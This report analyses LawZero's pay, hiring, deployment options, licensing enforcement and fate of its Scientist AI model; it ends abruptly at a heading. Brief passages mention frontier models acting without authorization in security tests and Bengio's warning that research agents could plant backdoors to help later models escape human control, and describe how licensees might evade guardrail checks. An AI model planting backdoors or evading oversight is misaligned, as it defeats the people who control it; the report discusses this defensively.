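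At the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about US$1.5 million per employee that year. A few huge awards probably raised this average above what a typical employee received. The awards cost OpenAI no cash but reduce its existing owners' share of the company.

Shares can also gain value after a company grants them. The OpenAI Foundation's stake rose about 54% in value between October 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, an employee's US$1.5 million in shares would have grown to US$2.3 million over the same period. Employees can sometimes sell their shares, as current and former OpenAI employees did in October 2025, when they sold about US$6.6 billion worth.

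The most extreme offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025. According to the New York Times, it offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about US$250 million over four years after he turned down half that amount. Deitke had led work on Molmo, an Ai2 model that handles images and text, before leaving to help found a start-up. The offer averaged US$62.5 million a year, about 43% of Ai2's total spending in 2024.

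LawZero pays ordinary salaries. The job site JobLeads lists C$80,000 to C$120,000 for LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)*, C$90,000 to C$130,000 for the *Senior ML Research Scientist Montreal* and C$120,000 to C$160,000 for the *AI Safety Research Lead Montreal*, though it may have estimated these ranges. LawZero's *Legal Counsel* advertisement gives no salary but lists a 4% pension contribution and another 8% of salary for savings or bonuses, regardless of performance. With the same benefits, a research lead at the top of the range would get about C$179,000, or US$128,000. OpenAI's average stock award alone was nearly 12 times that amount.

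LawZero couldn't match that in cash. If Canada and Germany paid their C$300 million evenly over five years, one year's money would cover 28 people at US$1.5 million each and leave nothing for computing.

OpenAI paid a few people very well while it was still purely a nonprofit. Its tax filing for 2016 shows about US$1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, its research director, and over US$800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, who had joined only in March. Together they received nearly two-fifths of the roughly US$7 million that OpenAI spent on pay and benefits for 52 people. LawZero could also pay a few top researchers far more than everyone else, but this would be harder to defend if it used public money. Opposition politicians could easily criticize pay like Sutskever's, which would be about C$2.7 million at today's exchange rate.

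### What the law allows

Neither Canadian nor American law sets a maximum salary for a nonprofit's staff. In 2010 a Canadian member of parliament proposed a bill to limit salaries at charities to C$250,000, but it never became law.

If LawZero is a registered charity, it can pay people what their work is reasonably worth. If it overpays a director or another insider, the Canada Revenue Agency can fine it 105% of the excess and may revoke its registration. It would also have to publish the salary bands of its ten best-paid positions, with the highest band starting at C$350,000. A tax-exempt nonprofit that isn't a charity can also pay reasonable salaries, but it can't make its income available for its members' personal benefit.

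American rules are more detailed. If a charity overpays someone with substantial influence over it, that person owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if they don't repay the excess in time. The board can protect itself by having directors with no personal interest approve the pay, compare it with pay for similar jobs and record their reasons. The comparison can include jobs at companies, so high pay in the AI industry helps justify high pay at a charity.

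An American charity also generally owes a 21% tax on whatever it pays an employee above US$1 million a year. Until 2026 this tax covered mainly the five best-paid employees, but it now covers all of them. A salary of US$5 million therefore costs the charity

$$5 + 0.21\times(5-1) = 5.84 \text{ million US dollars.}$$

These rules would matter to LawZero mainly if it opened an American affiliate. In Canada, its budget would limit what it could pay a good researcher far more than the law would.

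### LawZero's staff and its targets

LawZero had 15 staff at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and about 30 in early 2026. Patriquin counted about 40 in July, and LawZero doesn't seem to have published a figure since. From launch to July, it had a net gain of about 25 people in 13 months, or about two a month. To reach 100 by July 2027, as its co-president Sam Ramadori hopes, it would have to add five a month.

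Such growth would leave less money for computing. If each employee cost C$200,000 a year, including benefits and office space, a staff of 100 would cost C$20 million, a third of the hypothetical C$60 million a year from the two governments. A staff of 200 would cost two-thirds of it, and LawZero couldn't keep spending most of its money on computing unless it raised a good deal more.

LawZero made its first senior hires locally. Ramadori came from BrainBox AI, a Montréal company that uses AI to run buildings. Philippe Beaudoin, a former Google engineer who co-founded the Québec company Element AI, came from his own start-up. Neither came straight from a leading AI laboratory. LawZero also lists affiliates with posts elsewhere, including professors at Toronto, Stanford and Polytechnique Montréal. These affiliations give it access to people it might not be able to hire, though they have other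 work to do.

LawZero has advertised for a director of evaluations, a position that matters particularly for safety because the director would build a team to test LawZero's claims independently of the main research group. A good candidate would have to understand frontier models well enough to find faults in Scientist AI, and companies want the same people to test their own models.

The planned office in Berlin should help LawZero hire, since some European researchers won't move to Canada, but it will also divide a small team between two continents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that how quickly LawZero can build a first guardrail from an open-weight model depends on how many people it gets and how fast they solve the engineering problems. Some of that work, such as deciding which databases count as verified sources when preparing the training data, needs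 good engineers more than famous researchers.

### Bengio's appeal to the companies' staff

Bengio addressed his open letter of 8 October 2026 to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to take part in a race that might end in catastrophe, and told those who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack "time, and people like you".

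Bengio argues that safety staff are not slowing the race enough to justify staying. He writes that the companies' leaders warn of catastrophe but act as if they had no choice about the pace. He sees the same fatalism among their employees and quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic. Coxon described colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. He thought that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

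Many others share at least some of these worries. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. LawZero could grow from 40 staff to 100 by hiring fewer than one in twenty of them.

But the July letter is also evidence for staying at the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training after their models had acted without authorization in security tests, and Fortune attributes these steps partly to the growing concern. People outside the companies could not have put the same pressure on them. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models, though, so the pauses may not have slowed the race much.

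A researcher who moves from a company with 4,000 employees to LawZero reduces the company's staff by 0.025% and enlarges LawZero's team of 40 by 2.5%. This favours moving, as long as the researcher can do comparable work at LawZero. Someone who studies how the newest models deceive their testers might not be able to, because LawZero doesn't have those models.

Bengio's appeal also conflicts with his hope that AI companies will help pay to train Scientist AI at full scale. In the interview, he said that the companies mainly lack attention to spare, because competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. If so, LawZero needs sympathetic people inside the companies who can explain why an unfamiliar method deserves a few months' work. A letter that persuaded all of them to leave would strengthen LawZero's research but make it harder to convince the companies to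 support Scientist AI.

No prominent researcher seems to have publicly announced a move to LawZero because of the letter. Two months is a short time for people with visas, families and unvested shares to change jobs. Some people who leave will instead go to a university, a government institute or a start-up that can offer shares. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* mentions an OpenAI robotics leader who left over the company's contracts with the Pentagon, a reason that has little to do with wanting to build Scientist AI.

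### Can the mission make up for lower pay?

People do accept less money for work they value. When OpenAI started in December 2015, Sam Altman warned Elon Musk by email that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by US$100,000 to US$200,000 a year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later said he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. But a mission that attracts researchers may not be enough to keep them. Ian Goodfellow went back to Google in 2017, about a year after he joined OpenAI.

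There is a rough estimate of what freedom to publish is worth. The economist Scott Stern, in a study published in 2004, compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish offered about a quarter less. If a researcher could earn $W_c$ at a company and $W_n$ at a nonprofit, the discount the nonprofit is asking for is

$$d = 1-\frac{W_n}{W_c}.$$

For a LawZero research lead on US$128,000 who could earn US$500,000 elsewhere, $d$ is about 74%, or three times Stern's figure. If the lead could earn US$1.5 million, $d$ would be 91%. Biologists choosing jobs decades ago aren't a close match for AI researchers, but freedom to publish is unlikely to make up for a pay gap this large by itself.

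Anthropic's experience suggests that a mission can help keep even very well-paid staff. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 64% at Meta. But Anthropic's staff also held shares that were rising fast, so this doesn't show whether they would have stayed for LawZero's wages.

Most of LawZero's potential recruits don't have an offer from OpenAI, though. A new PhD at Mila may be choosing between a postdoctoral post and a local company, and LawZero's pay looks respectable next to either. Montréal is much cheaper than San Francisco, and Canada can be attractive to foreign researchers who have trouble getting an American visa. French is an obstacle for some, since Québec favours French speakers when it selects permanent immigrants. LawZero's growth so far shows that it can hire on these terms, but not how many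 people it has lost to better offers or whether it can hire the few who know how to manage a very large training run.

Some of those few may soon be able to afford a pay cut. Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and after a listing its employees could sell theirs once any lock-up period ends, often after about six months. LawZero's salary would matter little to someone with US$10 million. The year after a listing could be one of the best times to recruit Anthropic's staff, though the time around the listing itself is probably the worst.

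### How pay affects control of the laboratory

When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at US$86 billion. LawZero's staff have no such sale to protect. If a company bought Scientist AI, the money would go to LawZero, not to its researchers. The researchers could therefore judge an offer by its effect on the mission, and they could make a bad deal much less attractive to the buyer by threatening to resign.

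This protection is limited because staff who own no shares today could still gain from a conversion. If a new company worth US$5 billion set aside 10% of its shares for 100 employees, each would receive shares worth US$5 million on average, about 39 years of a research lead's pay. The lower LawZero's wages are, the more tempting such a plan becomes. LawZero's directors could reduce the temptation by promising that no employee will ever receive shares in a company that takes over its work, but they would need a binding rule to make the promise last.

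Former employees of AI companies usually keep the shares they have earned, so a LawZero researcher could be testing a guardrail for Claude while owning several million dollars of Anthropic stock. LawZero could ask such people to disclose their holdings and keep them out of decisions about companies whose shares they own. If it required them to sell everything before joining, it would lose some of the best candidates, and they might not be able to sell before the company goes public.

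Employees can also push a board in the wrong direction for reasons other than money. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero is particularly interested in people who care enough about the mission to dedicate themselves to it. Such people would defend the mission, but they would also be impatient if they thought LawZero was about to lose the race for safe AI because it lacked computing power. If an investor offered the chips and the board refused, they might leave to work for the investor.

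### Could AI do the work instead?

AI agents now do much of the programming that research engineers used to do, so LawZero may need fewer people than it planned, and computing would then take up more of its budget. Suppose an experiment needs C$8,000 of a researcher's time and C$8,000 of computing. If agents cut the researcher's time to a tenth and cost almost nothing to run, the total would fall from C$16,000 to C$8,800. LawZero could run 1.8 times as many experiments for the same money, and computing would account for 91% of the cost instead of half.

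LawZero's rivals can do this too, with more chips and sometimes with better models than the ones they sell. At US$2.50 an hour, the C$200,000 that LawZero might spend on one employee would rent between six and seven H100s for a year. The chips would be the better purchase if LawZero needed experiments more than ideas. But the contextualisation method and the assumptions in the safety case still need a lot of thought, so for now a good researcher is probably worth more.

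LawZero also has a special reason to be careful with other companies' agents. Bengio warned in the interview that an AI used for AI research could plant backdoors in the code it writes, to help later models escape human control. Scientist AI is meant to have no hidden goals, so if agents wrote its training code, people would have to check that the agents hadn't given it one. This would use up some of the time the agents saved.

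A very small staff would also make the board's job harder. If ten people with a large cluster could run the whole project, only they would know firsthand how LawZero was training its model. A company that wanted to take over the work would need to persuade only a few of them to leave.

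## How could Scientist AI reach users without the nonprofit losing control?

A guardrail protects people only if the organisations that run AI agents use it. LawZero doesn't run those agents, so it needs partners. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that the leading AI companies might not pay attention to Scientist AI even if it did very well in experiments.

LawZero would keep the most control by running the guardrail itself and selling access to it. But the companies whose agents most need checking will probably want a copy of the model on their own machines. Once they have one, LawZero can forbid misuse but often won't be able to detect it.

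### What LawZero has said about deployment

Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero sees "multiple pathways" and that its immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. She also imagines companies such as Cohere building LawZero's method into their own models, and perhaps one day a new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude. LawZero could keep the tool on its own machines, but Cohere would control the method once it was built into Cohere's model.

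Bengio expects the first users to be in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. When his interviewer suggested the military and banking, he agreed that early versions would probably go to such fields. Selling to a bank would be uncontroversial, but selling to a defence ministry would immediately raise the question of whether Scientist AI could become a tool of domination, which he wants to prevent.

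Be Giant describes the goal as giving control of AI to the people who use and deploy it, instead of the few companies that build it. If that means letting each hospital or bank decide what the guardrail blocks, LawZero would give up some of its control.

LawZero doesn't appear to have published a price, a licence or the name of a customer, or to have decided whether it will release the weights. It has six main options:

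| Route | Who holds the weights | Who earns | What LawZero can take back | How control tends to slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | LawZero | LawZero | Access, at once | A few large customers become indispensable |
| Non-exclusive licence | Each licensee | LawZero and the licensees | The right to use the model, though copies may survive | Breaches go unnoticed |
| Exclusive licence | One licensee | Mostly the licensee | The licence, if the licensee breaks its terms | The licensee's improved version replaces the original |
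| Wholly owned subsidiary | LawZero or the subsidiary | LawZero, through the subsidiary | Everything, by replacing the subsidiary's directors | Staff and income move into the subsidiary |
| Spin-off with outside shareholders | The spin-off | All its shareholders | Only what its contract with the spin-off reserves | The spin-off issues new shares or sells itself |
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone | Nothing | Control ends on release |

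### A service run by LawZero

If LawZero runs the guardrail as a service, the customer's agent sends each proposed action to LawZero and waits for an answer. LawZero can update the guardrail for all customers at once and cut off a customer that misuses it.

The cost of running the guardrail depends on how many actions it checks. A guardrail with 400 billion parameters that reads 5,000 tokens about each action would need about $4\times10^{15}$ operations per check. That is ten seconds of an H100's time at 40% utilisation, or about 0.7 US cents at US$2.50 an hour. A million checks a day would cost US$2.5 million a year, which a few banks could easily pay. A billion a day would cost US$2.5 billion a year. Customers would eventually cover this, but LawZero would have to sign contracts for the chips first.

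A large AI company would also have to send an outsider details of what its customers' agents were doing, including the customers' source code and private files. Few companies would agree to that, and some of their customer contracts would forbid it.

Bengio also described a technical problem in the interview, saying that an imperfect guardrail is "hopeless" against a fully adversarial agent because an agent trained to get past it will eventually find a loophole. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one neural network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. LawZero can't do this for a customer that brings its own agent. The strongest version of the design therefore requires LawZero either to provide its model to the company that builds the agent or to start building agents itself.

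### Licences and the Broad Institute's conditions

A non-exclusive licence lets several companies run their own copies of Scientist AI on LawZero's terms. Developers already attach conditions to weights that anyone can download. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, says these licences are increasingly customised and can require much more than giving credit. For example, Lawfare notes that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

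The best-known ethical conditions on licences come from biology. The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes. In 2016 it gave the seed company Monsanto a non-exclusive licence to use CRISPR in crops. Monsanto could not use it to develop tobacco products, to make gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population, or to make sterile seeds, which farmers have to buy again every year.

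These conditions name specific acts, and outsiders can check some of them. For example, anyone can plant a seed and see whether the crop is fertile. LawZero would find it much harder to check what a licensee did with a model in the licensee's own data centre.

Broad also has a stronger legal position than LawZero because, as long as its patents stand, it can sue people who use the method even if they never signed a contract. Copyright may not protect model weights, because no human writes them, so LawZero's conditions might bind only the companies that agreed to them. Trade secret law could help against someone who stole a copy.

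LawZero could try to patent its methods, but it has already published much of its theory. Canada and the United States generally give inventors a year after publication to apply, while Europe generally gives them none. For anything LawZero first disclosed in its 2026 safety case, the year ends around mid-2027.

For human therapies, Broad gave an exclusive licence in 2014 to Editas Medicine, a start-up that the Broad scientist Feng Zhang had co-founded. The usual argument for exclusivity is that a company won't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on clinical trials if a competitor can then sell the same treatment. In 2017 the law professors Jorge Contreras and Jacob Sherkow objected that such deals let one company control the use of CRISPR across thousands of genes. Broad partly limited this control by letting other companies apply, after an initial period, to work on genes that Editas wasn't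 pursuing.

A company willing to spend billions on training Scientist AI at full scale could make the same argument for exclusivity. LawZero should be very reluctant to accept it. An exclusive licence to one AI company would leave every other company's agents unchecked, and the licensee could shelve the guardrail if the guardrail made its products less useful. The licensee would also normally own its improvements, so after two or three generations its version might be the only one good enough to use. If LawZero had no other way to pay for training, it could at least limit exclusivity to one field, set a deadline for deploying the guardrail, and keep the right to license any improvements to others.

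### Does the Gates grant already carry a licence?

LawZero may already have given one funder a licence. The Gates Foundation requires "global access" from the projects it funds. Grantees must share what they learn promptly and widely, and make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people in developing countries who most need them.

The foundation backs this up in its standard grant agreement, which gives it a licence to whatever the grant pays for and to any earlier technology needed to use it. The licence is worldwide, free of charge and irrevocable. The foundation can use it only to achieve global access, which can include modifying the technology and passing the rights on to others. Grantees can ask to change or drop the licence if they show that another arrangement would serve global access better.

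LawZero didn't mention access conditions when it announced the grant, and it isn't public whether the grant includes these terms. It probably includes some version of them, because they are the foundation's normal policy. They might cover only the benchmarks and algorithms that the grant pays for. But if the finished model depended on those algorithms, there could be a dispute about how much of the model the licence covered.

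Such a licence works very well for a vaccine, because a company that buys the patent can't then price out poor countries, and it would protect LawZero's work from the same kind of capture. But Scientist AI can do harm if somebody removes its guardrail, and LawZero couldn't revoke the foundation's rights if one of the foundation's partners did this. The foundation has no obvious reason to be careless with a dangerous model. Still, LawZero could ask to provide access in developing countries through a service, so that it never had to hand over the weights.

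### Could LawZero enforce a ban on tools and further training?

Suppose LawZero lets a bank use Scientist AI to check its payment agents. Under the contract, the bank may not connect the model to software that acts on its answers, except to block actions. It also may not train the model further. These rules are meant to prevent the worst kinds of drift, but how well they work depends on who holds the weights.

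If the bank holds the weights, LawZero could start by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. But the bank could show inspectors an untouched copy and run a modified one elsewhere. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, so a second copy would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

The bank wouldn't even need a second copy of the full model. A common method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a square matrix of weights $W$ with $d$ rows, the adapted model uses

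$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The add-on has $2dr$ numbers while the original has $d^2$, so with $d=8192$ and $r=16$ it is only 0.4% as large. The checksum of the original file would still match.

LawZero could do better by testing the system in use. An unmodified copy should give almost exactly the same probabilities as LawZero's own. If LawZero's copy puts a risk at 2% and the bank's product puts it at 5%, somebody has probably changed the bank's version. But this test works only if LawZero can send questions to the system the bank uses.

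A breach of the ban on tools leaves no trace in the model's weights. The bank could query the model in a simple loop and so turn it into an agent that seeks out the most profitable loan offers. LawZero would probably learn of the breach only from an audit of the bank's software or from an employee. Audits would need to be unannounced and cover the records of what the chips had run.

If LawZero did catch the bank, it could end the licence and ask a court to order the bank to delete its copies. Damages are less useful, because they normally compensate LawZero for its own losses, which might be close to nothing even if the bank's customers lost a great deal. Under Québec law, a contract can set a penalty in advance, though a judge can reduce one that is abusive. A large penalty would deter the bank, but only if the bank thought it had a fair chance of being caught.

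If the bank only sends queries, it never has LawZero's weights and so can't train them. It could still train its own model to copy the answers, so the contract should forbid that separately. LawZero could also make misuse harder by accepting only descriptions of proposed actions, deciding for itself which questions about harm to ask, and replying "allow" or "block" without a probability. Those replies would be of little use to a program looking for the most profitable loan offer.

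This works much less well if customers can change the threshold for the same action. Each answer then halves the range in which the probability can lie, so seven answers would locate it to within one percentage point ($\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$). LawZero could let customers choose a threshold when they sign up and limit how often they change it.

LawZero could also inspect the queries. If one in 1,000 belonged to a forbidden use, a reviewer who read 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Recognising it would be harder, especially if the service answered general questions, because a question about loan profits might come from either an analyst or an automated loop.

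LawZero can cut off a customer in minutes. But if the bank's agents kept running without a guardrail, cutting off the bank would put the bank's own customers at risk, and LawZero might hesitate to do it. The contract should therefore require the agents to stop whenever the guardrail is unavailable.

As a compromise, customers that won't send their data out could run Scientist AI on their own premises. The hardware that can hide a running model from a cloud supplier's staff could also hide it from these customers. A bank, for example, would keep the machine in its own building, while LawZero would hold the keys and renew them every month. LawZero would see fewer queries than if it ran the model as a service, but it could prevent further training and withdraw access. This looks like the best route for large AI companies, if the hardware proves secure enough against owners who have months to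 attack it.

### A company that LawZero owns

On paper, a wholly owned subsidiary gives LawZero more control than licensing Scientist AI to someone else would, because LawZero appoints the subsidiary's directors. But it also creates an organisation with its own staff, customers and need for money, which is how OpenAI's nonprofit began to lose control in 2019.

Mozilla shows that this isn't inevitable. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox web browser, set up the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 as a taxable subsidiary and has kept full ownership. Mozilla's problem has been its dependence on one customer, Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine even though its own browser, Chrome, competes with Firefox. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google.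 Google therefore provided roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's total revenue.

Muhlheim was testifying in an antitrust case in which the American government wanted to ban such payments. He warned that losing them could put Firefox out of business. So a nonprofit that exists partly to keep the web open was in court defending payments from the web's most powerful company. Google had this influence without owning any shares in Mozilla. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue.

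Mozilla could still bargain because it had more than one possible buyer. In 2014 it made Yahoo the default search engine in the United States, and in 2017 it used a right in that contract to leave and go back to Google. A LawZero subsidiary that earned most of its income from one AI company would have trouble publishing a serious flaw in that company's agents. LawZero could limit any customer to, say, a quarter of the subsidiary's income, though it would be tempted to raise the limit when a large order arrived.

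Canadian tax law may push LawZero towards a subsidiary anyway. The rules depend on its tax status, which it doesn't appear to have announced:

- **A registered charity** can run a business only if volunteers do nearly all the work or the business is linked to its purpose and subordinate to it. LawZero could easily argue that guardrails are linked to AI safety. It would be harder to call the business subordinate once sales staff outnumbered researchers. The penalty for an unrelated business starts at 5% of its revenue and rises to 100% for a repeat offence, and the charity can lose its registration. A charity classed as a private foundation can't run any business at all.
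- **A nonprofit that isn't a charity** is exempt from income tax only if it operates for purposes other than profit. The Canada Revenue Agency accepts incidental profits but holds that deliberately earning a profit can end the exemption, even if the organisation spends the money on its mission. Courts have sometimes been more lenient.
- **A nonprofit scientific research corporation** has a separate exemption with stricter conditions. It can't carry on any business or acquire control of another company, so it couldn't use a subsidiary either.

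A subsidiary pays tax on its profits, but it can deduct charitable gifts worth up to 75% of its income. Suppose it earns C$10 million and the tax rate is 26.5%. It could give C$7.5 million to LawZero, pay about C$0.7 million in tax on the rest, and pay LawZero the remaining C$1.8 million as a dividend. LawZero would get about C$9.3 million in total. If LawZero weren't a charity, the subsidiary couldn't deduct the gift, and LawZero would get at most C$7.35 million.

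LawZero could reduce the risk of losing control by keeping the weights and giving the subsidiary only a licence that LawZero can end. The subsidiary would have customers and salespeople, but a buyer couldn't get Scientist AI by buying the subsidiary. The subsidiary's managers would feel market pressure to release products quickly, so LawZero's board would also need to keep the power to decide when a model is ready.

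### A spin-off with outside shareholders

The Allen Institute for AI used to run an incubator that helped researchers and entrepreneurs start companies. One of those companies, Xnor.ai, made image-recognition software small enough to run inside a cheap camera. The security-camera company Wyze used the software to tell people apart from pets and passing cars. Ali Farhadi, who co-founded Xnor.ai, later became the institute's chief executive.

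In late 2019 Wyze told customers that Xnor.ai had ended the contract and that they would lose this feature. In January 2020 news came out that Apple had bought Xnor.ai, reportedly for about US$200 million. The sale was a success for the incubator, which existed to create companies. Another of its start-ups, Lexion, sold for US$165 million in 2024. By then the incubator had become independent of the institute.

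None of this damaged the institute's mission, because it never depended on who owned a camera program or Lexion's contract-management software. A similar sale would be much worse for LawZero. If an AI company bought a guardrail spin-off and ended its contracts, the agents of the buyer's competitors could lose their protection within weeks.

Keeping a majority of the shares would protect LawZero's control only briefly. If LawZero owned 51% of a spin-off and the spin-off then sold new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, LawZero's stake would fall to $0.51\times0.8\approx 41\%$. Special voting shares could preserve its control, as they do for the OpenAI Foundation. But investors usually expect to sell eventually, and they would press LawZero to agree to a sale when a good offer came. LawZero would be safer if it spun off only products that could fail or be sold without much harm, such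 as a drug-discovery tool that accessed Scientist AI through a service.

### Publishing the weights or the methods

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Bengio says his group takes advantage of leading open models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that American institutions need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Being able to inspect a guardrail would be very useful, but anyone free to adapt it could turn it into an agent. An attacker with a copy could also privately test millions of harmful actions on the guardrail until it approved one.

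LawZero could publish part of its work and withhold the rest. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, recommends opening models in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. For example, LawZero could publish a small model for researchers to attack and keep the large one on its own machines. The small model might share some of the large one's blind spots, so LawZero would need to check for these before release.

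Publishing methods is less risky than publishing weights, because others would still have to pay for training. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one of LawZero's short-term plans is to publish its contextualisation pipeline, the software that prepares the training data. If Anthropic or Google used it to build their own guardrails, LawZero's work could protect far more people than its own service could reach. LawZero would earn nothing from this and couldn't stop a company from leaving out consequence invariance.

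LawZero could still control the name. Anyone may copy Firefox's code, but Mozilla owns the trademark and objected when Debian, a free operating system, distributed a modified version as Firefox, so Debian called its version Iceweasel from 2006 to 2016. LawZero could register a trademark and allow it only on guardrails that had passed its tests, including an inspection of how the developer trained them. A company could sell its guardrail under another name, but if insurers or regulators started to ask for the mark, companies would have a reason to accept the inspection. LawZero could then withdraw the mark from a company that later changed its training.

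## What would happen to the models if LawZero closed, merged or converted?

LawZero's contracts and encryption protect Scientist AI only while LawZero has people to enforce the contracts and hold the keys. If it closed, Canadian law would probably act as an asset lock, a rule that keeps an organisation's property for charitable or public-interest use. But it would protect LawZero's money much better than its models. Creditors would have a claim on the assets before charities did, the board could sell a model before any closure, and staff could take their knowledge to a company.

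The table assumes that LawZero is a federal nonprofit, which it doesn't appear to have confirmed.

| Ending | Who decides | Who must approve | Where the model goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure with all debts paid | The members | Two-thirds of the votes cast | A charity or public body, or a buyer if LawZero sells it first |
| Bankruptcy | A trustee | The creditors' representatives, and sometimes a court | Probably the highest bidder |
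| Merger with another nonprofit | Both boards | Two-thirds of the votes cast by each side's members | The merged organisation |
| Sale to a company | The board | Two-thirds of the votes cast by members, if LawZero sells nearly everything | The buyer |
| Departure of the staff | Each employee | Nobody, unless the new employer also wants a licence | The files stay and the know-how leaves |

### Who may receive what is left

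Under the *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act*, a registered charity, or any nonprofit that gets more than C$10,000 a year from public donations or Canadian government grants, must leave its remaining property to one or more "qualified donees" when it closes. The law firm Carters (2013) notes that this low threshold covers many organisations. If LawZero is a federal corporation, it is almost certainly one of them. If its articles don't include the rule, its liquidator must ask a court to order the same result.

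Qualified donees are registered charities and other listed bodies that tax law treats similarly, according to the Council on Foundations (2021). The list includes municipalities and the federal government. A recipient needs this tax status but doesn't have to share LawZero's mission or know how to guard a model. A food bank or Canada's defence department could therefore lawfully receive the weights of Scientist AI, while the German government, which is helping to pay for them, could not.

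Québec law may be better on this point. If LawZero is a provincial nonprofit, the Civil Code probably requires property that came from outside contributors to go to an organisation with similar objectives, if one exists.

The rule is stricter for registered charities, which can owe a tax equal to 100% of their remaining assets if they lose their registration, according to an old Corporations Canada guide. A charity can avoid the tax by spending the assets on its charitable work or giving them to eligible charities within about a year. The federal government isn't an eligible recipient for this purpose, so if LawZero is a charity, giving the weights to a ministry could be expensive.

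### If the money runs out

If LawZero closed while it could still pay its debts, its members would vote for the closure and its directors would carry it out. The directors could either hand the model over as it is or sell it and give away the proceeds. Anyone with a legal interest could ask a court to supervise the closure. If the court ordered a liquidation, the directors would lose their powers to a liquidator, who could sell the model privately or at auction.

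If LawZero went bankrupt, the ordinary process for closing a nonprofit would stop while a trustee in bankruptcy was in charge, under the Government of Canada's rules. The trustee would raise money for creditors. A lender with security over the weights could take them, and charities would receive only what remained after everyone else had been paid, which is usually nothing in a bankruptcy.

LawZero's largest creditor would probably be a computing supplier. Suppose LawZero had signed a five-year computing contract for C$150 million and failed after two years. The supplier could claim up to C$90 million for the remaining three years, less what it could earn by renting the machines to somebody else. If LawZero owed C$10 million to everyone else, the supplier could hold 90% of the creditors' votes, because creditors vote in proportion to their claims. It could then choose the inspectors who approve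 the trustee's sales, which could give it a large say over who bought Scientist AI.

Sensitive data can be auctioned when a company goes bankrupt, as happened with 23andMe, an American genetic-testing company. In 2025 the drug company Regeneron offered US$256 million for most of the business, including genetic data from millions of customers. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder then won with a bid of US$305 million. A nonprofit can therefore buy sensitive assets out of a bankruptcy, but it may need a lot of money at short notice.

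Canada and Germany might rescue LawZero before this happened, and would have good political reasons to. But governments don't always save institutions they fund. Ontario's Laurentian University, for example, sought court protection from its creditors in 2021 and cut dozens of programmes.

### Do funders have rights in what they paid for?

A donor who gives money without conditions normally has no claim to what the money produces. But if someone gave LawZero property on condition that it be returned when LawZero dissolved, the liquidator would have to give it back. Such a condition could cover donated computers, but normally not a model that LawZero had trained on them. If the Gates Foundation has its standard irrevocable licence, that licence would probably outlast LawZero.

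The governments' rights depend on agreements that LawZero doesn't appear to have published. Lobbied Canada's *LawZero*, a third-party copy of lobbying records, shows that LawZero discussed the Strategic Response Fund, a federal programme for industry, with officials, but this doesn't prove that the programme is paying LawZero. Large federal agreements with industry often require a minister's consent before the recipient sells the resulting technology or moves it abroad, and German research grants can restrict the use of technology they fund outside Europe. If LawZero accepted both conditions, an American foundation trying to rescue Scientist AI might need permission from two governments.

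Those terms could stop a bad sale, but they could also let a ministry reject every recipient except one it controlled. The governments could become creditors themselves if an agreement let them demand their money back after a breach.

LawZero may not own everything it would need to transfer. Yoshua Bengio's website lists him as both a full professor at the Université de Montréal and LawZero's co-president, so the university might have a claim to some of his inventions, depending on its policy and his contract. The same could be true of LawZero's other academic affiliates and their universities. Some training data may also have licences that don't allow a transfer. A recipient could then get the weights without the right to use the data or patents needed to improve them.

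### If another nonprofit absorbs LawZero

A merger would affect the models least. The merged organisation would take over LawZero's property, contracts and debts, so nobody would have to move a copy of the models.

Mila is the obvious merger partner because LawZero started there and works in its headquarters, as Patriquin reports. But a federal nonprofit can merge directly only with another federal nonprofit, so if the two come under different statutes, one would first have to move to the other's. LawZero could instead transfer its property to Mila. Either way, LawZero's members would normally have to agree. If Mila turned out to be LawZero's only member, it could approve the deal for both organizations.

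The main risk of a merger with Mila is that Scientist AI would become one project among many. Mila's directors would have to weigh it against the work of more than a thousand researchers and partnerships with companies, some of which build agents. The merger agreement could keep a separate safety committee that controls the weights, but the merged organisation's members could later remove the committee unless someone outside the organisation had the right to object.

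### If LawZero sells Scientist AI to a company

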